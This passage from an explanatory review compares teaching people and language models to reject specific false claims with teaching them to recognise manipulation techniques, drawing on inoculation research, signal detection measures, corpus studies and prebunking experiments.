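# Training language models to recognise manipulation techniques instead of memorising false claims

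## Two ways to train against falsehoods, and how success is measured

Misinformation is false or misleading information, regardless of who spreads it or why. Fact-checkers mostly fight it one claim at a time, after the claim has begun to circulate. Since the 1960s, psychologists have worked on defences that people receive before they encounter such claims. Researchers are now trying similar defences on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from large amounts of text and can repeat the falsehoods in it.

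One way to defend a person or a model against falsehoods is claim-level training, which teaches them that particular statements are false, usually with a correction for each. The other is technique-level training, which teaches them to recognise manipulation techniques on any topic. These are rhetorical or argumentative devices that make a message persuasive without supporting it, such as the false dichotomy, which offers two options as if there were no others, or scapegoating, which blames one group for a problem with many causes. Technique-level training is difficult in large part because a message can use one of these techniques and still be true.

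### One claim, two training examples

An invented message might read, "Doctors won't tell you that pine-needle tea cures pneumonia in two days. Either you trust nature or you let the drug companies keep you ill."

A claim-level example would pull out the factual statement and answer it:

> Claim: pine-needle tea cures pneumonia in two days. Verdict: false. Correction: no tea cures pneumonia. Doctors treat bacterial pneumonia with antibiotics, and delaying treatment can be dangerous.

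Someone who learned this would be able to judge the same claim in different words. They might also learn something broader, perhaps that herbal teas do not cure serious infections, which would help them judge a new claim about nettle tea and sepsis but not a rumour that a brand of inhaler contains asbestos.

A technique-level example would keep the wording and comment on that:

> The second sentence presents a false dichotomy between trusting nature and staying ill, since a patient can drink tea and take antibiotics. The first sentence hints at a cover-up but gives no evidence of one.

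A good teacher would add an example of the same device from an unrelated field ("Either we ban phones in schools or we give up on teaching"). The reader might then suspect the inhaler rumour if it came with a false choice or a hint of a cover-up. But the lesson teaches hardly any medicine, and a reader with only this lesson would have no reason to doubt a friend who calmly wrote that pine-needle tea cures pneumonia.

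| New message | Truth and wording | Help from the claim-level lesson | Help from the technique-level lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Two days of pine-needle tea will clear up pneumonia." | False, plain | Yes, it is the same claim | None |
| "They are hiding it from you: this inhaler contains asbestos." | False, loaded | None | Yes, the cover-up hint stands out |
| "This inhaler contains asbestos." | False, plain | None | None |
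| "Whooping cough can stop a baby's breathing. Vaccinate, or gamble with your child's life." | True, loaded | None | Worse than none: a likely false alarm |

Claim-by-claim defence fails against new claims because somebody has to check them first. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín et al., 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, points out that checkers examine misconceptions one at a time while other people produce and spread them much faster. A language model that screens content has the same problem with events more recent than its training data. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye et al., 2026) argues for teaching techniques because the facts change from one falsehood to the next, while the borrowed authority, appeals to fear and hints of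 a cover-up stay much the same.

Two experiments offer weak evidence that technique-level training works less well on plain falsehoods. In *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022) surveyed players before and after *Bad News*, a fifteen-minute browser game in which the player builds a fake-news empire and learns six manipulation techniques. In the first experiment, players rated seven misleading posts, six of which used a technique from the game, and the average reliability rating fell from 2.58 to 2.22 on a seven-point scale, or 0.37 standard deviations. In the second, they rated false headlines that made no explicit use of the six techniques, and the average accuracy rating fell from 2.52 to 2.41, or 0.10 standard deviations. The smaller drop in the second experiment is what one would expect, but the comparison is loose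 because the experiments used different items, asked different questions and had no control group that skipped the game.

Loaded wording in true messages causes the opposite error. Reputable outlets sometimes sensationalise too, as van der Linden and colleagues note, so a reader who takes every loaded phrase as a mark of falsehood will throw out accurate reporting. (Guo and colleagues add a reminder to their own lesson on techniques for this reason: a claim can use a persuasion strategy and be true.)

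Some messages are also hard to classify as true or false. In 2021 the *Chicago Tribune* ran a headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline was technically accurate, but it implied that the vaccine had killed the doctor, which no evidence at the time showed. The article became the most shared story on Facebook in the first quarter of that year. A claim-level trainer has no false statement to correct here, but a technique-level trainer can point out that the headline implies one event caused another just because it happened first.

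### Inoculation theory

Training people to recognise manipulation techniques comes from inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the early 1960s. Just as a vaccine uses a weakened virus to prepare the body for the real one, a weakened argument presented with its refutation should prepare a person to resist a stronger one.

*Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion* (Compton, Jackson and Dimmock, 2016) describes the standard message as having two parts. The first is a forewarning that someone will challenge the audience's beliefs, which gives people a motive to prepare. The second, which McGuire called refutational pre-emption, raises some of the likely counterarguments and answers them. For example, an anti-smoking lesson might warn teenagers that their friends will pressure them, quote the claim that smoking isn't really bad for you, and explain why that claim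 is wrong.

In his early experiments, McGuire tried to protect correct beliefs that participants already held and hardly anyone questioned, such as the benefits of toothbrushing and penicillin. He argued that refuting some counterarguments would also protect people against others that the lesson never mentioned, and Compton and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) that supports this. This is a form of transfer, but it protects one existing belief against different counterarguments, and a reader who meets a new rumour often has no settled belief to protect.

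When inoculation research later moved to teaching techniques, the lesson's purpose became preparing people for misinformation it had not mentioned. In the climate-misinformation experiments of *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, the inoculating texts explained a misleading style of argument but left out the specific misinformation that participants later read. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) took the approach to YouTube, and they give a practical reason for the change in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*. It can be hard to establish what is a fact, especially in politics, but a teacher can prepare people for a familiar trope without knowing which claim it will appear in next.

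Psychologists now distinguish issue-based from technique-based inoculation, which correspond to claim-level and technique-level training respectively. "Prebunking" is a broader term for any defence given before the misinformation. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* points out that it can include warnings and labels that are not inoculation.

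### Fine-tuning, prompts and cutoffs

A language model can receive either kind of lesson through fine-tuning or through its prompt. Fine-tuning is further training on new examples. It adjusts the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that its behaviour depends on, so the change persists. A prompt is the text the model receives when someone uses it. Instructions in a prompt do not change the weights, and they affect the model only while the text is present. A briefing is an explanation of manipulation techniques given to a model in its prompt, or to a person on a page, before they judge any claims.

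Claim-level and technique-level training differ in what their examples are meant to teach, but a model may learn something else from them. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes "model immunisation", which means fine-tuning a model on false claims paired with corrections. These examples are claim-level, but the model is meant to learn the patterns of phrasing that false claims share. Only a test on unfamiliar material can show whether it has.

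Training cutoffs make one such test possible, because a model cannot have memorised a verdict on a claim about events that happened after its training data end. Such claims test judgement rather than recall fairly cleanly, though general knowledge can still help. Guo and colleagues gave 240 false claims about events after October 2023 to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model with a cutoff in that month. The model reported relevant general knowledge of the topic for 122 of them.

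### A ladder of transfer

If a model learns to reject the 500 claims in its training set and nothing else, it is no use against the rest of the world's misinformation. Raza and colleagues make this point and ask for tests across subject areas, framings, languages and time. Together with the question of untaught techniques, their list suggests a ladder, on which each step takes the test material further from the lesson:

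1. New wording: the pine-needle claim again, paraphrased.
2. New claim: another false cure, say onion poultices for bronchitis, after lessons on other health claims.
3. New topic: a false dichotomy about school budgets, after lessons that took all their examples from health.
4. New technique: a scapegoating message, after lessons that covered only false dichotomies.
5. New language: a message in Spanish, after lessons in English.
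6. Later date: a claim about events that happened after the training.

The order is only rough. A rumour about next month's news may use a familiar technique in a familiar language, which would make it easier to recognise than an old message that scapegoats. A study that changes several things at once can show whether transfer happened, but not which change mattered.

Claim-level training should pass the first step easily but may struggle with the second. Technique-level training is meant to pass the second and third steps, and the fourth is much harder. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden distinguish "umbrella" protection, which covers new examples of a technique taught in the lesson, from "cross-protection", which covers messages that use another technique or none. They tested cross-protection with plain false headlines, but leave open whether a lesson on, say, conspiracy theories would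 help against impersonation.

### Separating judgement from suspicion

If a group rejects more false claims after a lesson, its members may have become better at telling false claims from true ones, or they may just have become more willing to call any claim false.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, separates these two changes. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the model. Applied to misinformation, the model assumes that every item gives the judge a weaker or stronger impression of falsity. False items give stronger impressions on average, but the distributions for true and false items overlap. The judge sets a threshold, called the criterion, and labels everything above it false. Lowering the criterion catches more false items but also mislabels more true ones. To catch more false items without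 mislabelling more true ones, the judge needs the two distributions to overlap less.

Let H be the share of false items that the judge calls false, and F the share of true items that the judge calls false. Let z(p) be the point on a standard normal curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has a share p of the curve to its left, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

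The first quantity, d′, measures discrimination, which is the distance between the average false item and the average true one, in standard deviations. It is 0 for a judge who cannot tell them apart. The second, c, measures response bias, which is the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between the two averages. It is negative when the judge leans towards "false" and positive when the judge leans towards "true".

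Here is a lesson that seems to work:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| H, false items called false | 70% | 80% |
| F, true items called false | 30% | 42% |
| z(H) | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| z(F) | −0.52 | −0.20 |
| d′ | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| c | 0 | −0.32 |

The group now catches eight false claims in ten instead of seven, but its discrimination has not improved. Its criterion has moved, so it also rejects more true claims. Looking only at H would therefore make the lesson seem like a success. Had F stayed at 30%, d′ would have risen to about 1.37.

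Whether the shift helps depends on how much of what people read is false. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, argue that most people meet far more true news than false, so general suspicion would probably do net harm at scale. With the numbers above, in a feed of 100 items of which 10 are false, the group catches 7 false items and wrongly rejects 27 true ones before the lesson. Afterwards it catches 8 and wrongly rejects about 38. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the shift helps only where more than about 55% of items are false. Van der Linden and colleagues defend a little extra doubt about headlines that are mostly true but slanted, which seems reasonable, but a general shift of the criterion also increases doubt about true headlines that aren't slanted.

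None of these measures can be calculated unless the test includes true items. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, raise that objection to the YouTube study, which asked viewers only about headlines that did contain a technique. The formulas work equally well when the judge has to separate manipulative posts from neutral ones, but in the laboratory part of the YouTube study the manipulative posts were not always false, so a better score there is evidence of spotting manipulation, not falsehood.

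Some researchers, including Seabrooke and colleagues, count a hit as a true item that the judge calls true. This doesn't change d′, but it reverses the sign of c, so their "conservative" judge, who is reluctant to call anything true, has a negative c here. Also, d′ is free of response bias only if both distributions are normal with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov consider this assumption doubtful for some tasks, and it cannot be tested with yes/no answers.

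Ratings allow a measure that depends less on this assumption. On a scale from 1 (not credible) to 7 (credible), each point can serve as a criterion. The strictest criterion counts only 7s as "true", the next counts 6s and 7s, and so on. Plotting the share of true items counted as "true" against the share of false items counted as "true" at each criterion gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUC. This is the probability that the judge rated a randomly chosen true item as more credible than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance performance, and 1 is perfect. If the equal-spread assumption holds, the AUC can be calculated from d′, and for the group in the table it is about 0.77 both before and after the lesson.

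Many studies use a simpler measure, the mean-rating gap, which is the average rating of the true items minus the average rating of the false ones. But this gap also depends on how people use the rating scale. Higham and colleagues model judges whose impressions of true and false items always lie one standard deviation apart, and vary only how those impressions are converted into ratings from 1 to 7. The gap is 1.00 when the judges spread their ratings over the whole scale, 1.18 when stricter thresholds lower their ratings overall, and 2.18 when they give mostly 1s and 7s. The judges are equally good at telling true from false in all three cases, and the AUC varies by only 0.019.

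Higham had met this problem when marking student essays. After moving from Canada to Britain, he lowered his average mark from about 70% to about 62% without changing his mind about which essays were good. A lesson on manipulation could similarly change people's ratings without changing their underlying judgements, for instance by making the ratings more emphatic. Guo and colleagues use the mean-rating gap as their main measure and also report the AUC. Where the two disagree, the AUC is the better guide to whether people have learned to tell true from false.

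## Corpus studies: how far manipulation techniques mark false claims

Spotting a manipulation technique helps a reader judge whether a claim is false only if the technique appears more often in false claims than in true ones. How much it helps depends on both rates and on the share of claims the reader sees that are false.

### The base-rate argument

Suppose that 10% of the claims in a feed are false, and that 65% of the false ones use a certain technique. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a claim is false once the reader has spotted the technique:

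P(false | technique) = (0.10 × 0.65) / (0.10 × 0.65 + 0.90 × t)

Here t is the share of true claims that use the same technique. If t is 50%, the probability that the claim is false is about 13%, barely above the reader's initial 10%. If t is 10%, the probability is about 42%. Both values of t are hypothetical.

The calculation is simpler in odds. The reader starts at 1 to 9 and multiplies by the likelihood ratio, which is the technique's rate in false claims divided by its rate in true ones. That ratio is 1.3 in the first case and 6.5 in the second. A technique that is equally common in true and false claims has a ratio of 1, so it provides no evidence either way, even if every false claim uses it.

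A rare technique can have a high ratio and still be of little use. If it appeared in 2% of false claims and 0.2% of true ones (again hypothetical rates), spotting it would raise the probability that a claim is false from 10% to about 53%, but 98% of false claims would not contain it.

### A map of fact-checked claims

Guo and colleagues measured how often techniques appear in 214,646 claims, in 51 languages, that 236 organisations fact-checked between January 2019 and April 2024. They derived their list of techniques, which they call persuasion strategies, from the claims themselves. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read each claim in its original language and named up to five persuasive tactics, with reasons. This produced about 28,000 distinct codes, which two researchers compared and merged into 48 strategies. They then sorted 37 of these into 13 groups. Six groups follow the psychologist Robert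 Cialdini's principles of social influence, four are emotional, and three concern hiding, distorting or inventing information.

| Group | Share of claims | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 65.2% | Appeals to authority, false attribution, scientific jargon |
| Emotional appeal | 64.7% | Emotionally charged wording or scenarios |
| Manipulating information | 33.6% | Exaggeration, oversimplification, misleading statistics |
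| Appeal to fear | 30.0% | Using fear to influence the audience |
| Commitment and consistency | 26.6% | Cherry-picking, false dichotomy, appeal to tradition |
| Social proof | 20.9% | "Everyone believes it", anecdotes |
| Hiding information | 18.1% | Missing context, vagueness |
| Fabricating information | 12.4% | Unverified claims, fabrication |
| Vivid imagery | 11.0% | Detailed, picture-like description |
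| Unity | 7.1% | Scapegoating, "us versus them", nationalism |
| Conspiracy theory | 5.5% | Secret plots by powerful people |
| Scarcity | 5.3% | Urgency, novelty |
| Liking | 5.3% | Ridicule, guilt by association |

The false dichotomy and scapegoating, which prebunking lessons often teach, are rare. They appear in 1.9% and 2.1% of the claims.

Guo and colleagues also looked at which groups appear together. The simplest baseline assumes that groups occur independently, so two groups that each appear in 65% of claims would appear together in about 42%. But no claim could carry more than five labels, and this limit alone can make pairs appear together less often than independence predicts. The researchers therefore added a second baseline, a maximum-entropy model that keeps the observed number of groups in each claim and otherwise assigns groups at random, weighted so that each is about as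 common overall as in the data. The typical pair appears together about 24% less often than independence predicts, but only about 7% less often than this model predicts.

Against the stricter baseline, 13 of the 78 pairs of techniques appeared together clearly more often than expected, and 20 clearly less often. Conspiracy theories tended to appear with fear and fabrication, and appeals to group identity and prior commitments belonged to the same cluster. Fear and fabrication appeared together about 42% more often than expected. Authority and emotional appeal also often appeared together, but only because both are common.

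The cluster remained when the researchers removed every claim with a conspiracy label. It was also fairly consistent across languages. In all 15 languages with at least 3,000 claims, conspiracy theories appeared with fear and with fabrication more often than the baseline predicts. The median correlation between each language's full pattern of pairs and the pattern for the whole corpus was 0.83. This is slightly inflated because each language is part of the whole, but pairs of languages still had a median correlation of 0.70. The frequency of each technique varies much more. Conspiracy theories appear in 20.0% of Slovenian claims and 1.2% of Hindi ones, although different organisations chose the claims in each language.

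### The missing rate for true claims

Fact-checkers had rated 76.3% of these claims false or misleading, 19.4% unclear, and the remaining 4.3% true. The map therefore gives a rough value for the 65% in the Bayes example, but it gives no value for t, because Guo and colleagues pool the roughly 9,200 true claims with the rest. Even a separate count of the true claims might not be a reliable guide to ordinary news, because somebody had thought these claims worth checking.

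Some of the definitions make t hard to guess. An appeal to authority means referring to an authority figure to make a claim more credible, which would cover a good deal of accurate reporting on what ministers and scientists say. Other techniques are defined partly by falsehood. False attribution, which appears in 23.7% of claims, means citing a reputable source in support of false or misleading information. It should therefore be very rare in true claims, but a reader cannot apply the label confidently before checking the claim.

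The same difficulty applies to clusters of techniques. The link between fear and fabrication is extra evidence of falsehood only if it is weaker in true claims, and a corpus of mostly false claims cannot show whether it is. Suppose two techniques are each 1.5 times as common in false claims as in true ones. If they occur independently in both kinds of claim, seeing both multiplies the odds of falsehood by 2.25. If they coincide 1.4 times as often as chance among false claims, but only at chance among true ones, the multiplier is 3.15. If they coincide 1.4 times as often as chance in both, it is again 2.25.

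Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024) also left out trustworthy texts in *A Cross-Domain Study of the Use of Persuasion Techniques in Online Disinformation*, but they show how much the rates depend on the subject. They ran an automatic classifier over disinformation about Islam, COVID-19, climate change and the war in Ukraine. The odds of an appeal to authority were about 11 times as high in the climate material as in the other three on average, though the climate set had only 254 sentences. For accusations of hypocrisy, the odds were about 19 times as high in the Ukraine material. Loaded language made up more than a fifth of the techniques in three of the subjects but only 11% in climate disinformation. A warning sign that readers learn from war propaganda may therefore be of little use against climate disinformation.

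### Comparisons with credible texts

Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (*PCoT*, 2025) used five language models to search English news articles and social media posts for six broad strategies. On average, the models found at least one strategy in 92% of the disinformation and 72% of the credible texts. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so in a feed where 10% of items are false, finding a strategy in an item raises the probability that it is false only to about 12%.

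A reader who rejected every item containing a strategy would do only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.60. Out of 100 items, 10 of them false, they would catch 9 of the false ones but also reject 65 of the 90 true ones. Finding no strategy is better evidence, since it lowers the probability of falsehood from 10% to about 3%, but only about a quarter of the items would contain none.

These rates are approximate because the models did the labelling. On 536 news articles that people had annotated, the models' average F1 score was 0.72. F1 combines precision (the share of a model's labels that are right) with recall (the share of real cases it finds), and a perfect score is 1.

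Four of the six strategies were more common in disinformation than in credible text: attacks on reputation, simplification, distraction and manipulative wording. The other two, justification and calls (which include slogans), were about equally common in both. Justification here covers appeals to authority, popularity and fear, so two of the four most common groups in Guo and colleagues' map fall into a category that hardly separates disinformation from credible text. The category may hide differences between the techniques in it, but as Modzelewski and colleagues point out, citing experts is a normal part of legitimate argument.

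Other features separate texts better, but they separate propaganda from mainstream news, which is not quite the same as separating false claims from true ones. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (Faye, Icard and colleagues, 2026) compared 12,427 articles from five propaganda outlets with 2,371 mainstream articles about the war in Ukraine. In an earlier study of a small French sample, annotators had called 70% of the propaganda articles subjective, against 20% of the mainstream ones. If 10% of a reader's articles came from such outlets, the label "subjective" would raise the probability that an article was propaganda from 10% to about 28%. Across the 2026 paper's full collections, an automatic classifier found more loaded language, repetition, exaggeration and appeals to prejudice in the propaganda.

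However, the annotators marked false information in no more than 30% of the propaganda articles. The two collections also differ in genre. More than three quarters of the propaganda counted as opinion, while the share of straight reporting was over six times as high in the mainstream press. An honest opinion column might well look more like the propaganda than like a news report. (A simple method based on word frequencies told the English articles apart with 98.5% accuracy, which Faye and colleagues regard as a reason for suspicion, since it may not carry over to other sources.)

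Automatic labels add further uncertainty. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a classifier for 23 techniques. Across nine languages, its F1 score was 41.8 out of 100 when pooled over all labels and 23.7 when every technique counted equally. Real differences between true and false texts will look smaller than they are if a classifier makes the same errors on both, but larger if it mistakes the tone of an opinion piece for a technique.

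Corrections of false claims also use manipulation techniques. *Truth with a Twist* (2026) examined professional fact-checks and Community Notes, the corrections that users of X write and rate for each other. Raters found notes that used more techniques very slightly more helpful (a correlation of about 0.04). Oversimplifying causes and consequences was among the techniques associated with higher ratings. A reader trained to reject these techniques could therefore reject corrections as well as false claims.

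### Emotional language

Emotional wording is usually more common in false content. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a review of health misinformation in which 14 of 15 studies found more emotional argument and rhetoric in misinformation than in factual information. That count shows the direction of the difference but not its size.

The difference in sentiment between false and accurate claims can be small. *Characteristics of Political Misinformation Over the Past Decade* (2024) builds on work by Carrasco-Farré (2022), who found that misinformation relies on negative sentiment and appeals to morality. It scores the sentiment of statements checked by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). Misinformation averaged −0.08 and accurate statements −0.03. The difference is statistically significant, but a reader would hardly notice it in a single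 statement. Schlicht (2025), in *Analyzing the temporal dynamics of linguistic features contained in misinformation*, found that the gap in PolitiFact statements had recently narrowed because accurate statements had become more negative.

Two analyses of COVID-19 tweets reach opposite conclusions about anger and negative emotion in misinformation. *A Large-Scale Comparative Study of Accurate COVID-19 Information versus Misinformation* (2023) associates misinformation with anger and negative emotion, and other tweets with positive emotion. In *An Exploratory Study of COVID-19 Misinformation on Twitter* (2020), misinformation tweets contained less positive and less negative emotion than COVID-19 tweets in general, including less anger and sadness. The comparison group may explain the conflict. The 2020 analysis used a broad background of tweets about the pandemic, which presumably included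 many people talking about their own fears and frustrations. The misinformation was also less informal than that background, and a false rumour written like a news item looks calm next to such tweets. For someone whose feed is mostly friends talking, emotional wording could have a likelihood ratio below 1, making it weak evidence that a post is *not* misinformation.

In *Linguistic patterns in pandemic-related content*, false COVID-19 narratives used more emotional and fear-related words than factual content but lacked the punctuation that usually signals emotion. Readers taught to look for exclamation marks would have missed these narratives.

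### The same techniques on true and false climate claims

Corpus counts don't show whether a technique makes anyone believe a claim. Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen tested this in *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*. They first ran a classifier over 7,240 paragraphs about climate change from September 2023 and chose seven techniques that it detected in both mainstream and misinforming outlets. They treat the classifier's counts as approximate because they had not validated it on climate texts.

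They then wrote true and false climate statements, with and without the techniques, and showed eight of them to each of 5,121 people in Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and Poland. Participants rated their agreement with each statement's main claim on a six-point scale. They agreed with true claims 1.19 points more than with false ones. Adding a technique lowered agreement with true claims by 0.15 points and had no significant effect on agreement with false claims overall.

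The effect varied by technique. Name-calling lowered agreement with true claims by 0.35 points and with false ones by about 0.17. An appeal to authority raised agreement with false claims by about 0.17 points and had no significant effect on agreement with true ones. The either-or fallacy raised agreement with false claims by about 0.09 points and lowered it for true claims by 0.11. These effects may partly reflect clumsier writing, since the statements with techniques were longer and participants found them harder to understand. However, the overall pattern remained after the researchers controlled for ease of understanding.

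These people had taken no lesson on manipulation, yet they already rated true claims lower when the rhetoric was heavy-handed. Teaching them to distrust name-calling might reinforce that habit, and name-calling was not making false claims more believable anyway. A lesson on appeals to authority would be easier to justify, because those appeals did make false claims more believable. But accurate climate reporting also cites experts, so readers would have to learn to check whether the experts really said what is attributed to them.

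## Experiments on people: whether technique training carries over to new claims

To test technique-level training, researchers give one group a lesson on manipulation and another group something irrelevant, such as a video about freezer burn. They then show both groups messages that were not in the lesson. The result depends heavily on what the researchers measure, because a person can learn to spot a false dichotomy without getting better at telling true claims from false ones. Most of these experiments measure only whether people can spot a technique, or how much they trust posts that use one.

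Most of these experiments report Cohen's d, which here is the difference between the average scores of trained and untrained people, divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. It is different from the d′ of signal detection theory, which compares false items with true ones. If scores follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen trained person outscores a randomly chosen untrained one about 56% of the time when d is 0.2, and about 64% of the time when d is 0.5.

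### New arguments against the same belief

The least demanding test of whether a lesson carries over is a new argument against the belief it defended. McGuire and his colleague Demetrios Papageorgis began experiments on lessons of this kind in 1961. Psychologists now call a lesson "refutational-same" if it answers the arguments people will meet later, and "refutational-different" if it answers other ones.

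According to *Find the Fake* (Dugas, Pinzón and colleagues, 2024), John Banas and Stephen Rains found in a 2010 meta-analysis that inoculation had an average effect of d = 0.43 and protected people against new persuasive messages as well as the ones the lesson had answered.

Protection can spread to a different subject. Lewandowsky and Yesilada (2021), in *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation*, cite an experiment in which inoculating college students against persuasion about unprotected sex also made them more resistant to persuasion about binge drinking. Because that lesson dealt with a single issue, transfer to a new topic does not prove that people have learned to recognise a technique, since they may just have become more alert to persuasion.

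### From tobacco to climate change

In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017), John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker explained a manipulation technique to participants with an example from one topic, then tested them on another. The technique, known as "fake experts", presents people without relevant expertise as authorities to suggest that scientists disagree. The example was the tobacco industry's campaign to dispute the health risks of smoking. Participants then read climate misinformation that used fake experts, and the lesson reduced its influence.

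This is a frequently cited case of transfer across topics, but the lesson already linked the technique to the new topic. Chun, Durbin and colleagues explain in *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources* that the original text also warned readers that people were using fake experts to mislead them about climate change. They add that the protection appeared among strong supporters of free markets, and that a German replication in 2022 found no effect on climate beliefs except a small one in some free-market supporters. The German researchers suggested that many of their participants already held accurate beliefs, which left little room for improvement.

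Chun and colleagues then ran a larger test with 3,007 Americans. Half read the tobacco lesson, with one paragraph on climate change and another on genetically modified food, and the rest read an article about Delta Air Lines. Everyone judged headlines that quoted real or fake experts. One fake-expert headline quoted "Americans with university degrees in science" denying that humans cause global warming. Each participant then read a misleading article about one of the two topics and answered factual questions about both.

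At the end, 92.8% of the people who had taken the lesson correctly named fake experts as the tobacco industry's tactic. They were also less inclined to choose or believe headlines with fake experts, but not consistently more inclined to choose or believe headlines with real ones. Their beliefs about climate change were more accurate than the control group's, but their beliefs about modified food were not. Although nearly everyone had learned the technique, the researchers found no evidence on either topic that the lesson reduced the damage done by a full misleading article that used it.

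The lesson also told readers that scientists agree about climate change and the safety of genetically modified food, so it was partly training on specific claims. The improvement on climate could have come from that information rather than from the explanation of fake experts.

### One video against two opposed kinds of propaganda

Lewandowsky and Yesilada taught the techniques without mentioning the topic, Islam. Their five-minute animated video used hypothetical examples from politics to cover hasty generalisation (drawing a sweeping conclusion from a few cases), emotional appeals and polarisation (here, inflaming the differences between groups). A control group watched a video of the same length about bitcoin and the origin of money.

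The 591 participants, all living in Britain, then watched either an Islamophobic video or a radical-Islamist one. The researchers had scripted both around the three techniques from the lesson. People who had taken the lesson rated the propaganda as less reliable than the control group did (1.95 against 2.30 on a five-point scale, or about 0.3 standard deviations). Their agreement with it and their willingness to share it were each lower by about 0.2 standard deviations. The lesson made no difference to how angry they felt or to which video they chose next from an imitation YouTube sidebar.

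The effects were about the same size for both kinds of propaganda, which suggests that the lesson did not work by appealing to one political side. However, no participant watched an accurate or neutral video about Islam. A viewer who had become wary of every video after the lesson would have given much the same answers as one who had learned to recognise hasty generalisations. Lewandowsky and Yesilada think general wariness is an unlikely explanation, because inoculated people in another experiment became better at separating misinformation from real news. Their argument is reasonable, but that experiment used a different lesson and different test material.

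### Five short videos and matched posts

Roozenbeek and colleagues did include neutral material when they tested the videos they later showed on YouTube. In each of six randomised online experiments, between 1,068 and 1,095 Americans watched either a 90-second video about one technique or the video about freezer burn. The technique videos followed the usual inoculation pattern, with harmless, humorous examples, including one from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

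Everyone then rated ten invented social media posts on topics that the videos had not covered. Participants saw either a manipulative version of each post or a neutral one of similar content and length, chosen at random. They used seven-point scales to rate whether the post used the technique, how confident they were in that answer, whether the post was trustworthy and whether they would share it.

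In the table, the figures for recognition, trust and sharing are effects on the gap between manipulative and neutral posts. The figures for confidence cover manipulative posts only. An asterisk marks a result that is not statistically significant.

| Technique in the video | Recognition | Confidence | Trust | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Emotional language, repeated a year later | 0.67 | not measured | 0.44 | 0.34 |
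| Incoherence (arguments that contradict each other) | 0.62 | 0.04* | 0.19 | 0.10* |
| False dichotomy | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.10* | 0.11* |
| Ad hominem (attacking the person, not the argument) | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

This is good evidence that people can recognise a technique on a new topic after a very short lesson. Asking whether a post is manipulative just before asking whether it is trustworthy might influence the second answer, so the researchers varied the order of the questions in the repeated experiment. The effects stayed about the same. They also did not differ consistently by political views, education or many other traits.

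The effects on trust are much smaller than those on recognition, and part of the recognition effect may be vocabulary. In the false-dichotomy experiment, participants had to say whether each post "contains a false dichotomy". One group had just watched an explanation of the term and the other had learned about freezer burn. Scapegoating is a more familiar idea, and Roozenbeek and colleagues suggest that its video had less effect because the control group was already fairly good at spotting it. (They say the same about incoherence, though, where the effect on recognition was large.)

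None of the columns measures how well people judge truth, since a person could rightly call a post untrustworthy because it made a bad argument for something true. Roozenbeek and colleagues compare their recognition effects favourably with the d of 0.20 that other researchers found for a list of digital literacy tips, but that figure measured detection of false headlines. Their trust results, mostly between 0.10 and 0.32, would be a closer match, although they do not involve true and false claims.

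Later videos have had less consistent results. *Tune in to the prebunking network!* (Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) tested six more on about 3,200 people. They covered polarisation, conspiracy theories, fake experts, whataboutism (answering an accusation with a counter-accusation), moving the goalposts (demanding new evidence once the old demand has been met) and the straw man (attacking a distorted version of an opponent's argument). All six made people rate the relevant manipulative posts as more manipulative. But only the polarisation and straw-man videos made people better at telling manipulative posts from neutral ones, and the video about moving the goalposts seemed to increase distrust of both.

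### Real posts and plain falsehoods

Invented posts have the advantage that nobody can have seen them before. *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) reports a randomised trial of the *Bad News* game in which about 200 people rated the reliability of 18 invented posts. None of the posts appeared in the game, but each used one of the six manipulation techniques it teaches. On a seven-point scale, average ratings fell by 0.45 points among people who played *Bad News* and by 0.09 among those who played *Tetris* (d = 0.60). *Bad News* players also became more confident in their judgements. However, all 18 posts were misleading, so the trial could not show whether these players had also become more suspicious of accurate news.

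The 2022 experiments on the game included accurate news as well as misinformation that had really circulated. Roozenbeek and colleagues collected 2,188 responses from players. In the first experiment, the rating of two genuine news posts fell by 0.17 points and that of the misleading posts fell by 0.35, so the gap between them widened by only 0.18 points. Roughly half of the apparent improvement was a loss of trust in both kinds of post, although the misleading ones started near the bottom of the scale and had less room to fall. Two genuine posts are also too few to establish whether the game lowers trust in accurate news, and only one of them clearly dropped in rating.

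In the second experiment, which used the plain false headlines, players rated the accuracy of four true and four false headlines before the game and another eight afterwards. Half the players saw set A first, and the other half saw set B first.

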